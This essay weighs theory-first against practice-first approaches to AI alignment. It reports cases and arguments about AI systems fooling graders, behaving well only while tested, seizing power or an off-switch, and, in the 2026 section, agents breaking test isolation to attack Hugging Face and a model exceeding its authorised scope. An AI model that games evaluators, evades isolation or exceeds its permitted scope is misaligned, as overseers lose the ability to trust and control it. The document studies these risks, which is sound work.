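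For example, suppose an agent in state 1 can move either to state 2, where it stays for ever, or to state 3, from which it can move to state 4, 5 or 6 and stay there. If its goal assigns random values to the four final states, the best one is reached through state 3 three times out of four. Moving to state 3 is therefore the best choice for most goals, because it keeps more options open.

After half an hour, Turner remembered a paper that described such environments by the paths an agent could take through them rather than by its rules for choosing actions. He began proving whatever he could about small environments with no randomness. Six months later, he could explain a lot about instrumental convergence, but not everything.

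This is a good example of the general case being the wrong place to start. Turner was doing theory throughout, and he picked small cases because he could prove things about them. A model with a handful of states is as idealised as an infinite computer, so the example doesn't favour starting from real machines.

### Knowing the machine

No program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Programmers still write loops that they know will stop, because they choose the loop. Similarly, AI developers only have to align the mind they are building, not every possible one, and they choose its architecture, training data and rewards.

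Developers can also experiment on an AI in ways that would be impossible with people. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, points out that experiments on humans are slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law, whereas developers can test an AI on a huge number of inputs at computer speed. If the AI blackmails someone in a simulated test, they can vary the situation until they know what triggers the behaviour, then change the training and test again. Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after every change to summarise how an AI behaves on every input that is safe and available for testing.

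This is an advantage over a theorist who has to cover all agents. But developers choose the training process and get a network they mostly can't read, whereas a programmer who writes a loop can see why it stops. Bach and colleagues could find the tolerances in the source code, but nobody can yet do the same for whatever makes a model honest. Carlsmith points out that testing has limits too. Evaluators may be unable to tell whether a complicated action was good, they can't produce some situations in advance (such as a world in which someone has cured cancer), and the AI may deliberately behave well while they watch.

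### Searches that no AI can finish

Some feared failures occur only if the AI searches for a very long time. For instance, the agent that reasons its way into taking the $5 note instead of the $10 takes the $10 if it runs out of time first.

The same may be true of an AI whose plans a grader scores. Suppose one plan in every million is disastrous but gets a very high score from the grader. An AI that considers 100 random plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across such a plan. One that considers ten million will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it because it picks the plan with the highest score. An idealised agent that examines every possible plan would need a grader that never makes this mistake.

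Turner thinks this demand for robust grading comes from the idealised picture of an agent, and real alignment doesn't require it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An AI that cares only about how many diamonds a grader thinks a plan will produce has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whereas an AI that cares about diamonds themselves doesn't, because fooling itself wouldn't produce any.

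Elsewhere Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about whether she thinks he is working hard, so she has to see through every scheme he could think of. The other cares about working hard, so he doesn't look for such schemes, and he may walk away from friends who are discussing a video game because he expects it to distract him in class. His values don't have to be exactly right either. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well.

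Turner applies this to the problem, posed on Arbital, of designing an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. To make the problem simpler, solvers may assume unlimited computing power and an agent that never reasons about itself. Turner suspects that these simplifications make it unsolvable, because an agent that can't think about its own thinking can't decide to avoid the thoughts that would fool it.

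These simplifications relax the problem, but they also require an agent that uses its unlimited computing power to examine every plan. Without them, a designer could choose not to build such an agent.

Turner argues convincingly about that idealised agent, but less convincingly about how to build a better one. His sketch is a few lines of pseudocode in which the agent thinks of five changes to its plan and accepts the first it expects to yield more diamonds. He admits this leaves a lot out. Other researchers have replied that any useful AI must select strongly among plans, so something still has to make it select good ones. They add that a vague proposal can look safe merely because nobody can say in detail how it would fail. An AI that really values diamonds could also fall for a trick that somebody else designed.

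A limit on search also protects less than the arithmetic suggests, because the AI may not search at random. For example, people can use an image classifier's internals to work out which tiny changes to a picture will fool it, without trying every possible picture. An AI looking for a grader's mistakes could likewise find one after very few attempts, so what it is looking for may matter more than how many plans it can consider.

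### A lower target

Engineers sometimes make a problem easier by asking for less. According to Malik and Zhang, chip designers would like to know that a circuit will eventually respond to every request, but this is awkward to express as a satisfiability problem, so in practice they ask whether it will respond within a fixed number of clock cycles. That is often good enough.

Carlsmith lowers the target for alignment in a similar way. He asks only that an AI refuse the real chances to go rogue that it will actually get. Its values needn't be so good that people would be happy to see it pursue them without limit. By analogy, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the opportunity, even though the friend has never had one.

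Suppose an AI could seize power in a million kinds of situation, and has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in each. If it faced all of them, it would almost certainly seize power in at least one. But if it will only ever face 200, the chance that it never seizes power is about 98%. Failures in real systems are unlikely to be independent, since one bad motive could cause many of them, but facing fewer situations would still help.

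Carlsmith describes four steps towards this target. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions on inputs where a mistake would be safe. Second, they make sure it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs. Third, they make sure it still follows instructions when it could do catastrophic harm. Fourth, they make sure the instructions rule out going rogue. He thinks the fourth step may be fairly easy, since most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage or taking over the world. The other three are hard, especially the third, because developers can't directly test whether an AI will reject a chance to take over without giving it one.

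An AI also has some control over which situations it meets. Armstrong expects an AI that optimises hard to seek out unfamiliar ones. In Turner's contrary example, a man who is kind everywhere except in one particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive, can decide not to go there. Whether an AI seeks or avoids situations where it would behave badly depends on what it cares about, which is what the developers were trying to get right. The lower target is therefore easier to reach for an AI that already wants to behave well.

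### When the constraints lapse

Theory-first researchers can accept all four advantages but reply that they are temporary. An AI that can search only a few plans now may later be able to search many more. Carlsmith himself warns that safe tests become scarcer as AIs become more capable, because more situations give them a dangerous option. An AI that is good enough at manipulation could be unsafe to talk to, and one that is good enough at hacking could be unsafe to run on most computers. Each move to a more dangerous situation is another first attempt, though an early success would be some evidence that the approach works.

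Nate Soares expects the constraints to lapse suddenly, in what he calls a sharp left turn. He thinks an AI will become able to do well in many new areas at once, but its good behaviour won't carry over to them as well as its abilities do. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

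Soares applies this to training a second network to report what the first one knows. The method might work while both networks improve gradually through training. But humans gained much of their ability from culture rather than genes, and an AI might likewise gain abilities from something other than training, along with concepts that the second network can't interpret. He thinks developers who assume that a helpful property of current systems will last indefinitely are close to assuming the hard problem away.

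That is a fair complaint about any plan that never mentions the assumption. But he in turn has to assume that the sharp left turn will happen. He acknowledges that he isn't giving full arguments, and that the researchers in his dialogues are imaginary versions of real people whose views he may have misunderstood. If abilities improve gradually, developers will have time to notice that a method is failing, but after a sudden jump, years of good results from weaker systems might mean very little.

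### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth complains instead that practical work attracts people because they can do it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on something easier, gets small but tangible results, and keeps going, and funders keep paying him. Bob is visibly making progress on something, though it is hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems whether or not they matter.

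Researchers may also turn away from a hard problem before they have properly looked at it. Someone working on latent knowledge might wonder for a few seconds how to manage without trustworthy sensors, see nowhere to start, and go back to something easier. She can always justify this afterwards, perhaps by saying that a simplified version will still make some useful progress, or that her work is only meant for near-term AIs, which will then solve the harder problem. Either could be true, so it's hard for her to tell whether she is fooling herself.

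Wentworth assumes that most current work misses the hard part, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His account explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that alignment research has, and he grants that the easy problems might be the right ones. Theorists face the same temptation to work on easy problems. A mathematician can spend years proving theorems about random networks or infinite agents because those theorems are within reach, and will have tangible results to show for it.

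The best order of research also depends on whether partial solutions are useful. If alignment needs three parts and the third turns out to be impossible, a solution to the first may be useless, so researchers should look at the third part early. But a method that detects when a model's inputs are unlike its training data could reduce harm even if nobody solves the rest.

### What happened in 2026

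In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were given. This supports the practice-first side, because it suggests that once somebody has identified a failure and found a way to measure it, AIs can find ways to reduce it without a general theory of agency. If that holds more widely, developers could fix known problems much faster than human researchers alone would.

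Mitigating ten out of ten failures is less conclusive than it sounds. If the automated researchers could mitigate only 74% of all such failures, they would still succeed on all ten in a random sample about 5% of the time. These ten also weren't a random sample of all possible failures, because people can only target failures they have noticed. Mitigating a failure is not the same as eliminating it, and success on known failures is weak evidence about an AI that hides its failures from the people measuring them.

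A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

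Here a practical constraint failed while people were relying on it. The developers had treated the agents' isolation as a fixed feature of the test, but it held only as long as the agents couldn't get around it. The test wasn't one of Carlsmith's safe inputs. OpenAI also didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably behind an attack that had ended on 13 July.

According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This counts somewhat against Turner's argument, because agents that study the scorer look more like the child who cares about his mother's judgement than the one who cares about the work. But they may have cared about other things too. The break-in also doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake, or that a theory of idealised agents would have prevented it, and better isolation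 might have been enough.

Then in September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in. A practice-first researcher can point out that the tests worked, since they found the problem before the release. However, staying within an authorised scope is a modest target, much closer to Carlsmith's than to perfect values, and OpenAI missed it despite having full access to the model's architecture, data and training process. This shows that such access isn't yet enough to guarantee even modest good behaviour, though one failure doesn't show that the target is out of reach, and OpenAI may well fix the problem.

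The tests that stopped Astra caught misbehaviour that the model displayed during testing. They would have been much less useful against a model that stayed in scope whenever it suspected a test.

### Whether the constraint will hold

Practice-first researchers therefore have to show that the constraint making their problem easier will still hold when failure would be catastrophic. How hard this is depends on where the constraint comes from. The tolerances in simplex software are part of the program, so they apply to every new problem. Chip design has no adversary, but that is a fact about chips and shouldn't be expected to hold for a system that might benefit from deceiving its testers.

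Constraints on AI often depend partly on developers' choices and partly on things developers don't control. Developers can decide to cut an agent off from the internet, but whether it stays cut off depends on its abilities as well as theirs. They can decide to let it consider only a few plans, but a competitor who allows more may get a more useful product. And if an AI is safe only because it isn't yet good enough at something, that constraint will disappear as soon as somebody makes the AI better at it.

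If a safety method works because the AI can't find its grader's mistakes, developers can test it in advance by having other AIs look for those mistakes and recording how much effort it takes. If the effort falls with each new model, they can estimate roughly how long the method will last. They would also need to notice a failure within hours, at least if the system could do serious harm in a week.

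No single constraint has to last forever. Carlsmith hopes that AIs that are safe under today's conditions will help people make the next generation safe under harder ones. If each generation has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%, so the early constraints have to be very dependable. Each generation also has to finish its share of the work before the constraint that keeps it safe fails.

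## Carrying an idealised solution over to real systems

Theory-first researchers don't rely on today's constraints, so they don't need them to last. But they still have to carry the solution to an idealised problem over to a real machine, and their argument depends on this step more than on any other. People usually think of this step as approximation. The ideal design needs more computing power, better data or more cooperative people than anyone has, so engineers build the closest thing they can and hope it behaves almost as well.

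That hope is reasonable if small departures from the ideal cause only small losses. Write V(x) for how well a design x performs, x* for the ideal design, and d(x, x*) for the distance between them. The continuity condition is that for every loss ε people could tolerate, there is a distance δ such that

V(x) ≥ V(x*) − ε whenever d(x, x*) ≤ δ.

Cakes meet this condition, since a cook who uses 5% too little sugar gets a slightly worse cake. Passwords don't, because someone who gets eleven of the twelve characters right gets no further than someone who typed at random.

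Engineers also have to be able to build a system within δ of the ideal. A design that works only within a billionth of the ideal doesn't help engineers who can only get within a tenth. They also need the right measure of distance, because a design can match the ideal on nearly every item of a checklist and still be far from it in the respect that determines whether it works.

Shlegeris's *The theory-practice gap* starts from the "unaligned benchmark", the system developers would get if they trained purely for general capability and had no idea how it was thinking. He doubts that current alignment strategies could match it even in theory. In one such strategy, people answer hard questions with help from AIs, developers train a new system to imitate the answers, and that system then helps people with harder questions. The resulting system can only use reasoning that people can break into steps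 they understand, while the benchmark can use any reasoning that works.

His theory-practice gap is a further shortfall, the difference between the most capable system a strategy could align at its best and the most capable one people will actually align with it. The continuity condition limits this gap but doesn't help with the benchmark, because developers using a strategy that transfers perfectly could still lose out to those who don't bother with alignment.

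### Closer to the ideal, and worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that an economy can get worse by becoming more like the ideal one. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Theory of Second Best*, if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for being ideal, imposing the others is in general no longer best, even where that is still possible.

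Suppose buyers will take Q tonnes of a chemical at a price of 10 − Q. Each tonne costs the producer 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to people downstream, for which the producer doesn't pay. The full cost of a tonne is therefore 6. Subtracting it from what the buyers think the chemical is worth gives a total welfare of

W(Q) = (10 − 6)Q − Q²/2 = 4Q − Q²/2.

Welfare is greatest at 4 tonnes, where it is 8. Competing producers sell until the price falls to their cost, so 10 − Q = 2, they make 8 tonnes, and welfare is 32 − 32 = 0. A monopolist chooses Q to maximise its profit, (10 − Q)Q − 2Q, and makes 4 tonnes. The monopoly therefore produces the amount that maximises welfare, and a government that broke it up into competing producers would reduce welfare from 8 to 0.

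Dealing with only the pollution also does harm. If the government charges the monopolist 4 per tonne, the monopolist cuts production to 2 tonnes and welfare falls to 6.

| | Producer doesn't pay for pollution | Producer pays for pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 4 tonnes, welfare 8 | 2 tonnes, welfare 6 |
| Competition | 8 tonnes, welfare 0 | 4 tonnes, welfare 8 |

If output is h tonnes away from the best output, welfare is 8 − h²/2. A small error therefore reduces welfare very little, with no sudden jump of the kind that passwords have. The government goes wrong because it counts how many ideal conditions the market meets, which is a bad measure of how far the market is from the best output.

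The result also depends on how much damage each tonne does. If the damage were only 1 per tonne, welfare would be 24 under competition and 20 under monopoly, so breaking up the monopoly would raise welfare. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) repeats that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. He was answering Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that, when nobody can reach a full optimum, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy in quite general circumstances.

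Ng's position is appealing when a regulator knows nothing about side effects. Suppose she thinks each tonne is as likely to do 4 worth of good as 4 worth of harm. Competition then gives a welfare of 64 or 0, averaging 32, while monopoly gives 40 or 8, averaging 24. The ideal rule, competition, is therefore her best guess until she has reason to expect harm, but alignment researchers do have some idea of which way their systems will go wrong.

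*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is more dismissive, and treats the whole theory as a blackboard exercise that can't advance the analysis of real public issues. A blackboard example is still enough to refute the claim that closer to the ideal is always better, but it can't show how often the claim fails.

Something similar can easily happen with AI. Suppose the ideal system has perfect goals and plans perfectly, while the developers' actual system has slightly wrong goals and plans badly. Its bad planning keeps it from doing much damage. If the developers improve only its planning, it becomes more like the ideal system and much more dangerous.

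*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) gives a real example from machine learning. In a perfectly just world, race would be irrelevant to most decisions, so one proposal was to hide it from the model that makes them. But names and postcodes reveal much of the same information, and developers who can't see race find it harder to notice and correct unfair patterns.

### Comparing without a best option

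Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether they need an ideal. John Rawls thought they should work out the principles of a perfectly just society before dealing with injustice in the real one. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, replies that people can judge a Picasso against a Dali without first identifying the perfect picture. He also compares the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with a United States that had fixed only this problem. Neither is perfectly just, but the second is clearly better. Eighteenth-century campaigners against slavery could likewise be right about slavery without curing every other injustice.

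An ideal may not even help with such comparisons. In openDemocracy's account of Sen's view, knowing that someone considers the Mona Lisa perfect doesn't tell you how they would rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh.

Defenders of ideal theory mostly reply that reform takes many steps. A walker in fog who always goes uphill might finish on a low hill, although there is a higher peak across a valley. She never makes a wrong comparison, but to reach the peak she would have to go down first, and she has no reason to do that unless she knows roughly where the peak is. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises a case like this, in which a society could become more just in the long run by sacrificing one generation for later ones. The essay concludes that deciding such cases requires a theory of perfect justice.

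Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, defends a more modest ideal, one that doesn't claim to be complete. She thinks that people who work without any ideal run into the problem of the second best over time, but that a complete ideal can't accommodate how much people disagree. With an incomplete ideal, people can agree on a direction without agreeing on all the reasons for it.

Pattison thinks today's alignment methods favour Sen's side. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a model, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. Nobody has to say what a perfectly just answer would be, and developers fix new faults as they find them. He grants that an ideal might help later, for example with long-term planning or users from very different cultures.

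He is right that making chatbots more polite didn't require a theory of justice. But he is discussing moral ideals, and he explicitly sets aside the simplifying assumptions that scientists put into models, which are the kind of ideal most theory-first alignment researchers use. People also have to be able to make the comparison. Sen's judge can see both paintings, but someone comparing two reports from an AI that may have tampered with the cameras can't see what happened, and collecting more comparisons doesn't fix that.

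### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would know the 10^100th digit of π as soon as it knew what π was. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI described a more attainable ideal called a logical inductor, a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities as more statements are proved.

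The definition treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if somebody proves the statement, and the price of the share is the program's probability. Suppose an endless list of provable statements follows an obvious pattern, but each proof is slow, and the program keeps pricing each new statement at 50 cents. A trader who spots the pattern can buy one share of each and make 50 cents every time, without limit. A program counts as a logical inductor only if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited gains like this while risking a limited amount. So a logical inductor's prices for the list must approach $1 before the proofs arrive. If the digits of π have no pattern that a fast strategy can find, its price for "this digit is a 7" must settle at about 10 cents.

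This requirement ensures that, in the limit, the probabilities converge, become consistent with one another, and take the program's own future probabilities into account in a sensible way. But it allows any finite number of errors before then. If the program misprices the first 10^100 statements, the trader makes 5 × 10^99 dollars, which is still finite. You could replace the first 10^100 days of any logical inductor's prices with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor. The definition therefore doesn't restrict the probabilities the program assigns during any user's lifetime.

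Garrabrant and his colleagues did give an algorithm. Roughly, it simulates more and more of the possible traders and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined bets can't make money. This is far too slow to be useful. In an essay he co-wrote, Clifton doubts that standards of good performance like the one this algorithm meets provide much guidance on their own about what to do.

Using logical induction to make decisions raises two more difficulties, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes. First, it doesn't help the agent that reasons its way into taking $5 instead of $10, although some had hoped it would. An agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. If it always takes the $5, nobody can settle a bet about what the $10 would have been worth, so no trader can profit by correcting an unreasonable belief about it. Second, a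 reasoner sometimes does better by sticking to the policy it would have chosen before it learned some fact, and nobody knew how to make a logical inductor do this for facts it learns by calculating.

Supporters of logical induction answer that they never meant anyone to run it. They want to clear up questions that arise for both ideal and practical reasoners, and they expect good practical systems to approximate the definition closely enough for many of the results to carry over. They base this expectation, a continuity condition, mainly on intuition.

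Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, gives a subtler account of how such an ideal can be useful. Researchers first ask how a reasoner that lacks some perfection could approach it in the limit. While clarifying the concepts for that argument, they sometimes find a property worth having well before the limit. They can then forget about the limit, and the ideal becomes less important.

Betting shows what this might look like. Nobody can protect a forecaster against every fast trader, but they can protect it against a list of 1,000 particular ones. A standard method for combining the advice of K experts over T rounds, where each round's loss lies between 0 and 1, does worse than the best expert by at most

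√(T ln K / 2).

With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, that comes to about 186, or less than 0.02 a round. This guarantee applies to an ordinary computer on a particular day. However, researchers had such results about twenty years before logical induction, so they didn't need the grander ideal to find the useful property here.

An essay on Edge recommends replacing the ideal with bounded optimality, a standard for real agents that takes into account how long an agent needs to decide as well as how good the decision is. An agent that takes five seconds to work out that it should pull a pedestrian out of the way of a car is no use if the car arrives in three. This standard leaves much less to carry over to real systems because it already includes their limits. But whoever writes it has to know those limits, and finding the best program for a given machine may itself be very hard.

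### Criteria before algorithms

Vanessa Kosoy has tried to build a theory of agents around guarantees like the one for betting. In an interview with Will Petillo, she explains that her learning-theoretic programme starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory, and that she looks for what is missing from them and tries to supply it.

Most alignment researchers begin with an algorithm that might lead to very capable AI and look for ways to make it safe. According to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy instead looks first for precise criteria, or desiderata, that would make any algorithm meeting them safe, and then for algorithms that provably meet them. This approach is well suited to carrying results over to real systems, because a proof about every algorithm that meets a criterion applies directly, without approximation, to any real one that does.

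Her criteria mostly concern regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy:

Regret(T) = max over π of E[total reward of π over T steps] − E[total reward of the agent over T steps].

Suppose a machine has two levers, one of which pays $1 on 60% of pulls and the other on 50%. Somebody who knew this would pull the better lever every time and expect $600 from 1,000 pulls. An agent that chooses at random would expect $550, so its regret is $50. Over 100,000 pulls its regret is $5,000, because it keeps losing an average of 5 cents a pull. The regret of an agent that learns grows more slowly than the number of pulls, so its average loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

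An agent has to try things to learn, but it can try some things only once. For example, a machine might have two levers, the better of which pays an average of 60 cents a pull, and a third lever that the agent hasn't tried. In one possible world the third lever breaks the machine for good, and in another it pays $1 on 90% of pulls. The agent can't tell these worlds apart until it pulls the lever. Pulling it loses 60 cents a pull forever in the first world, and never pulling it loses 30 cents a pull forever in the second, so no agent can avoid permanent losses in both. Kosoy calls a state with this kind of permanent loss a trap. Most earlier guarantees rely on the assumption that there are no traps or that the agent can keep starting again, and neither assumption is useful if the trap is a catastrophe.

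Her solution is to add a human who shares the AI's set of actions, such as the keys on a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. She assumes that the human takes the best action at least some of the time and never walks into a trap, so if the human sometimes pulls the third lever, it must be safe. The AI only takes actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation, and it hands over less often as it learns. Kosoy proved a limit on the regret of such an AI that grows with the number of hypotheses the AI is considering rather than with the number of situations it might meet.

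This is an impressive way round an impossible problem, but it works in real systems only to the extent that the assumption about the human holds there. People who run a power station know from experience which levers not to pull, but nobody has that sort of experience with the decisions a much more capable AI would face.

### A world that fits none of the hypotheses

The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents also require that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. In the real world none of them can be, since the agent is part of the world and smaller than it.

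Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. It makes no claim about the even-numbered ones, which might follow a rule too complicated for any computer. Formally, the hypothesis is the set H of all the probability distributions that agree with it, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

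choose π to maximise the minimum, over μ in H, of the expected reward of π in μ.

Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the next odd bit is 0 and another pays $3 if the next even bit is 1. According to the hypothesis, the first is certain to pay $1, while the second might pay nothing, so the agent takes the first. If the even bits all turn out to be 1, the agent makes $2 less than it could have, but it still gets the $1 it was counting on. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary Bayesian one, but it holds in a world far more complicated than the agent. If the hypothesis is so vague that it permits any outcome, however, every policy has a terrible worst case and the guarantee is empty.

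*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* questions Kosoy's step from low regret to safety. Her argument is often indirect. An AI that seized its own off-switch would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so an AI that provably scores well won't seize it. The essay predicts that very capable systems will learn about the world by planning and by directing their own thoughts. It suggests that researchers would probably have to rule out misbehaviour such as seizing the off-switch before they could prove any limit on regret, in which case the proof would come too late to help.

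Kosoy answers that she isn't making strong claims about how future algorithms will work, and that a limit on regret is a useful requirement however they work internally. Q-learning, a simple method of reinforcement learning, already satisfies such a limit. She says people can't prove much about the version that uses deep neural networks because they understand deep learning so poorly.

### Matolcsi's review and Kosoy's reply

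David Matolcsi wrote a detailed and mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He doubted whether idealised models have much to do with real AI, which looks more like an inscrutable kludge than a tidy Bayesian reasoner. He also questioned the practical importance of puzzles such as ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that the things it cares about don't exist in the form it thought they did.

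Kosoy replied that neural networks are inscrutable only because people don't understand them yet, and that no law of nature prevents people from doing so. She added that very different algorithms can meet the same criterion. If transformers have low regret relative to some natural prior, which she considers very likely, they are already approximately Bayesian, however messy they look. Researchers would still have to find that prior and work out how fast the networks approach the ideal. She called this difficult, but pointed to considerable progress on networks with two or three layers.

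She thinks that if researchers can't say how values should survive an ontological crisis, they don't know what sort of mathematical object a value is, and that they have to know this before they can talk about making an AI's values match ours. This worries her more than the possibility that an AI will have such a crisis and misbehave.

Her first reply seems right but incomplete. A messy mechanism can satisfy a clean criterion, but "approximately Bayesian" describes only average performance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a network's regret over a million steps is 1,000. That averages 0.001 a step, but the network could still have done as badly as possible on a thousand of those steps. The average also covers only what the objective measures and the situations that came up. This might be good enough for chatbots, but if a system could do irreversible harm, researchers need to know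 where the bad steps are.

The missing prior is a bigger gap. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a mathematical description of the kinds of pattern that neural networks are good at learning, and that she hopes to fit deep learning into her theory once somebody finds one. Until then, her theorems apply to real networks only conditionally. She also argues for keeping the theory fully general, because today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to human-level AI, and because a theory that covers humans as well as machines could help define what it means for a machine to learn a person's values.

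### Agreement between ideal agents

Aran Nayebi's results start from a theorem of Robert Aumann's. If two ideal Bayesian reasoners begin with the same prior and each knows the other's opinion, they can't go on disagreeing. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the shared prior and counts how many messages the reasoners need. Suppose N agents have to agree about M objectives, to within an error of ε and with high probability. Even if they have unlimited computing power and all want to agree, the worst case takes at least about

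M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

He concludes that nobody can efficiently align an AI with all human values, and that a brain implant that lets a person communicate faster would not solve the problem.

With one person, one AI, 1,000 objectives and an error of 1/1,024, the formula gives 1,000 × 4 × 10 = 40,000 bits (ignoring a constant factor), or about 5 kilobytes, which is easily tractable. The bound becomes a problem only if the number of objectives grows with the number of situations. If 30 yes-or-no facts can matter, there are about 1.1 billion possible situations, and a separate objective for each would take about 43 billion bits, which would still fit on a phone. With 100 such facts, the total is about 5 × 10³¹ bits, more than any computer could handle. So it matters a great deal whether people's values differ from one situation to the next or follow from a few principles.

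Nayebi's bounds for agents with limited computing power are much worse. Under his assumptions about noisy messages and learning from samples, the number of steps can grow exponentially with D, the number of situations. With only 1,000 situations, e^D is about 10⁴³⁴.

He recommends keeping the set of values small, steering an AI through a narrower set of tasks where possible, and training it early on human preferences so that it starts out closer to a shared prior. Developers can't cover everything, and a coding assistant, for example, doesn't have to solve ethics, so they should also concentrate on the situations where safety is at stake.

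### A guarantee with room for error

Nayebi proposes giving an AI five objectives meant to make it corrigible, so that it lets people correct it or switch it off. In strict order of priority, the objectives are to defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task.

He proved that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee this, because a large enough reward for the task could outweigh any fixed penalty. Ranking the objectives prevents such trades. If each objective is scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 enforce the ranking. Losing one step on the top objective lowers the total by 1,464.1, while the other four together can add at most 1,464.

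Unlike the work on logical induction, Nayebi's result also meets a form of the continuity condition. If the AI plans imperfectly or has learned its objectives slightly wrong, the chance that it stops being corrigible grows only in proportion to those errors. For example, if the errors add at most 0.00001 to the risk at each step, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%. Over 100,000 steps the limit reaches 100%, so even a good result of this kind gives a useful guarantee only for a limited number of steps.

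One reader pointed out that strict ranking behaves oddly under uncertainty. With the weights above, a 0.1% chance of failing completely on the top objective subtracts 14.6, far more than the whole task is worth. An AI that can never be certain about deference might therefore never do any work. Nayebi replied that his safety objectives are checks on the next action, not forecasts about the distant future. For instance, the AI always satisfies the first one by waiting for approval. The reader accepted this but said that getting a real AI to be so short-sighted about safety would be the hard part.

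Nobody can verify the result for all time either. Nayebi shows that no procedure can decide, for every AI that may have been hacked, whether it will ever do something catastrophic. But auditors can efficiently check an AI's behaviour over a short, fixed period, and repeat the check as often as they like.

### When inefficient in theory means inefficient in practice

Nayebi concludes from his bounds that developers should avoid anything that is already inefficient among capable, ideal agents, because real agents also malfunction and don't always cooperate. Applying theory this way would be very useful, since theorists could save others from wasting years on hopeless plans.

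The chemical market shows how this can go wrong. Without pollution, welfare is 32 under competition and only 24 under monopoly, so monopoly is inefficient in the ideal setting. A regulator who followed the principle would break up the monopoly, but with pollution, that would reduce welfare from 8 to 0. A method can look bad in the ideal setting because a better alternative is available there, but that alternative may be unavailable or harmful in practice.

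An idealised result carries over to real systems much more safely when its proof covers every possible method. For example, no real engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than 1 − 300/600 = 50% of its heat into work. But the ideal engine that reaches this limit has to run infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power and couldn't drive a car.

Nayebi's bounds on communication are limits of this kind, because they apply to every way of exchanging messages. But they describe the worst case, so they show only that some collections of objectives take a great deal of communication to agree on, and people's actual values may not be among them. Someone who learns that you object to theft can make a good guess about your view of fraud without asking you.

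Real systems may not need so much agreement either. Nayebi observes that people disagree most of the time without civilisation ending, and that making a sandwich requires less agreement than running a nuclear power station. A developer who wants to use his bounds therefore has to show that the task needs close agreement on many unrelated values, which is plausible for an AI that governs a country but not for one that fixes bugs.

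Nayebi's advice to rank objectives instead of adding them into one reward is based on a proof that an ideal agent with ranked objectives stays corrigible. The proof doesn't show that developers can train a language model to have such objectives, or how much usefulness they would give up by trying. He treats both as questions for experiments.

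## Whether theory can come first without experiments and before a deadline

Nayebi leaves it to experiments to show whether developers can train a model to have ranked objectives. Altair thinks agent foundations can do without experiments for now, because its researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. Physicists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that with AI, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of each learning algorithm, and want to know what follows from them, such as what fraction of systems will show instrumental convergence. Chemists needed data because everyday experience fits many theories of matter. Altair doesn't think the same is true of agents, and expects his decades of life experience and a lot of discussion with other researchers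 to be enough.

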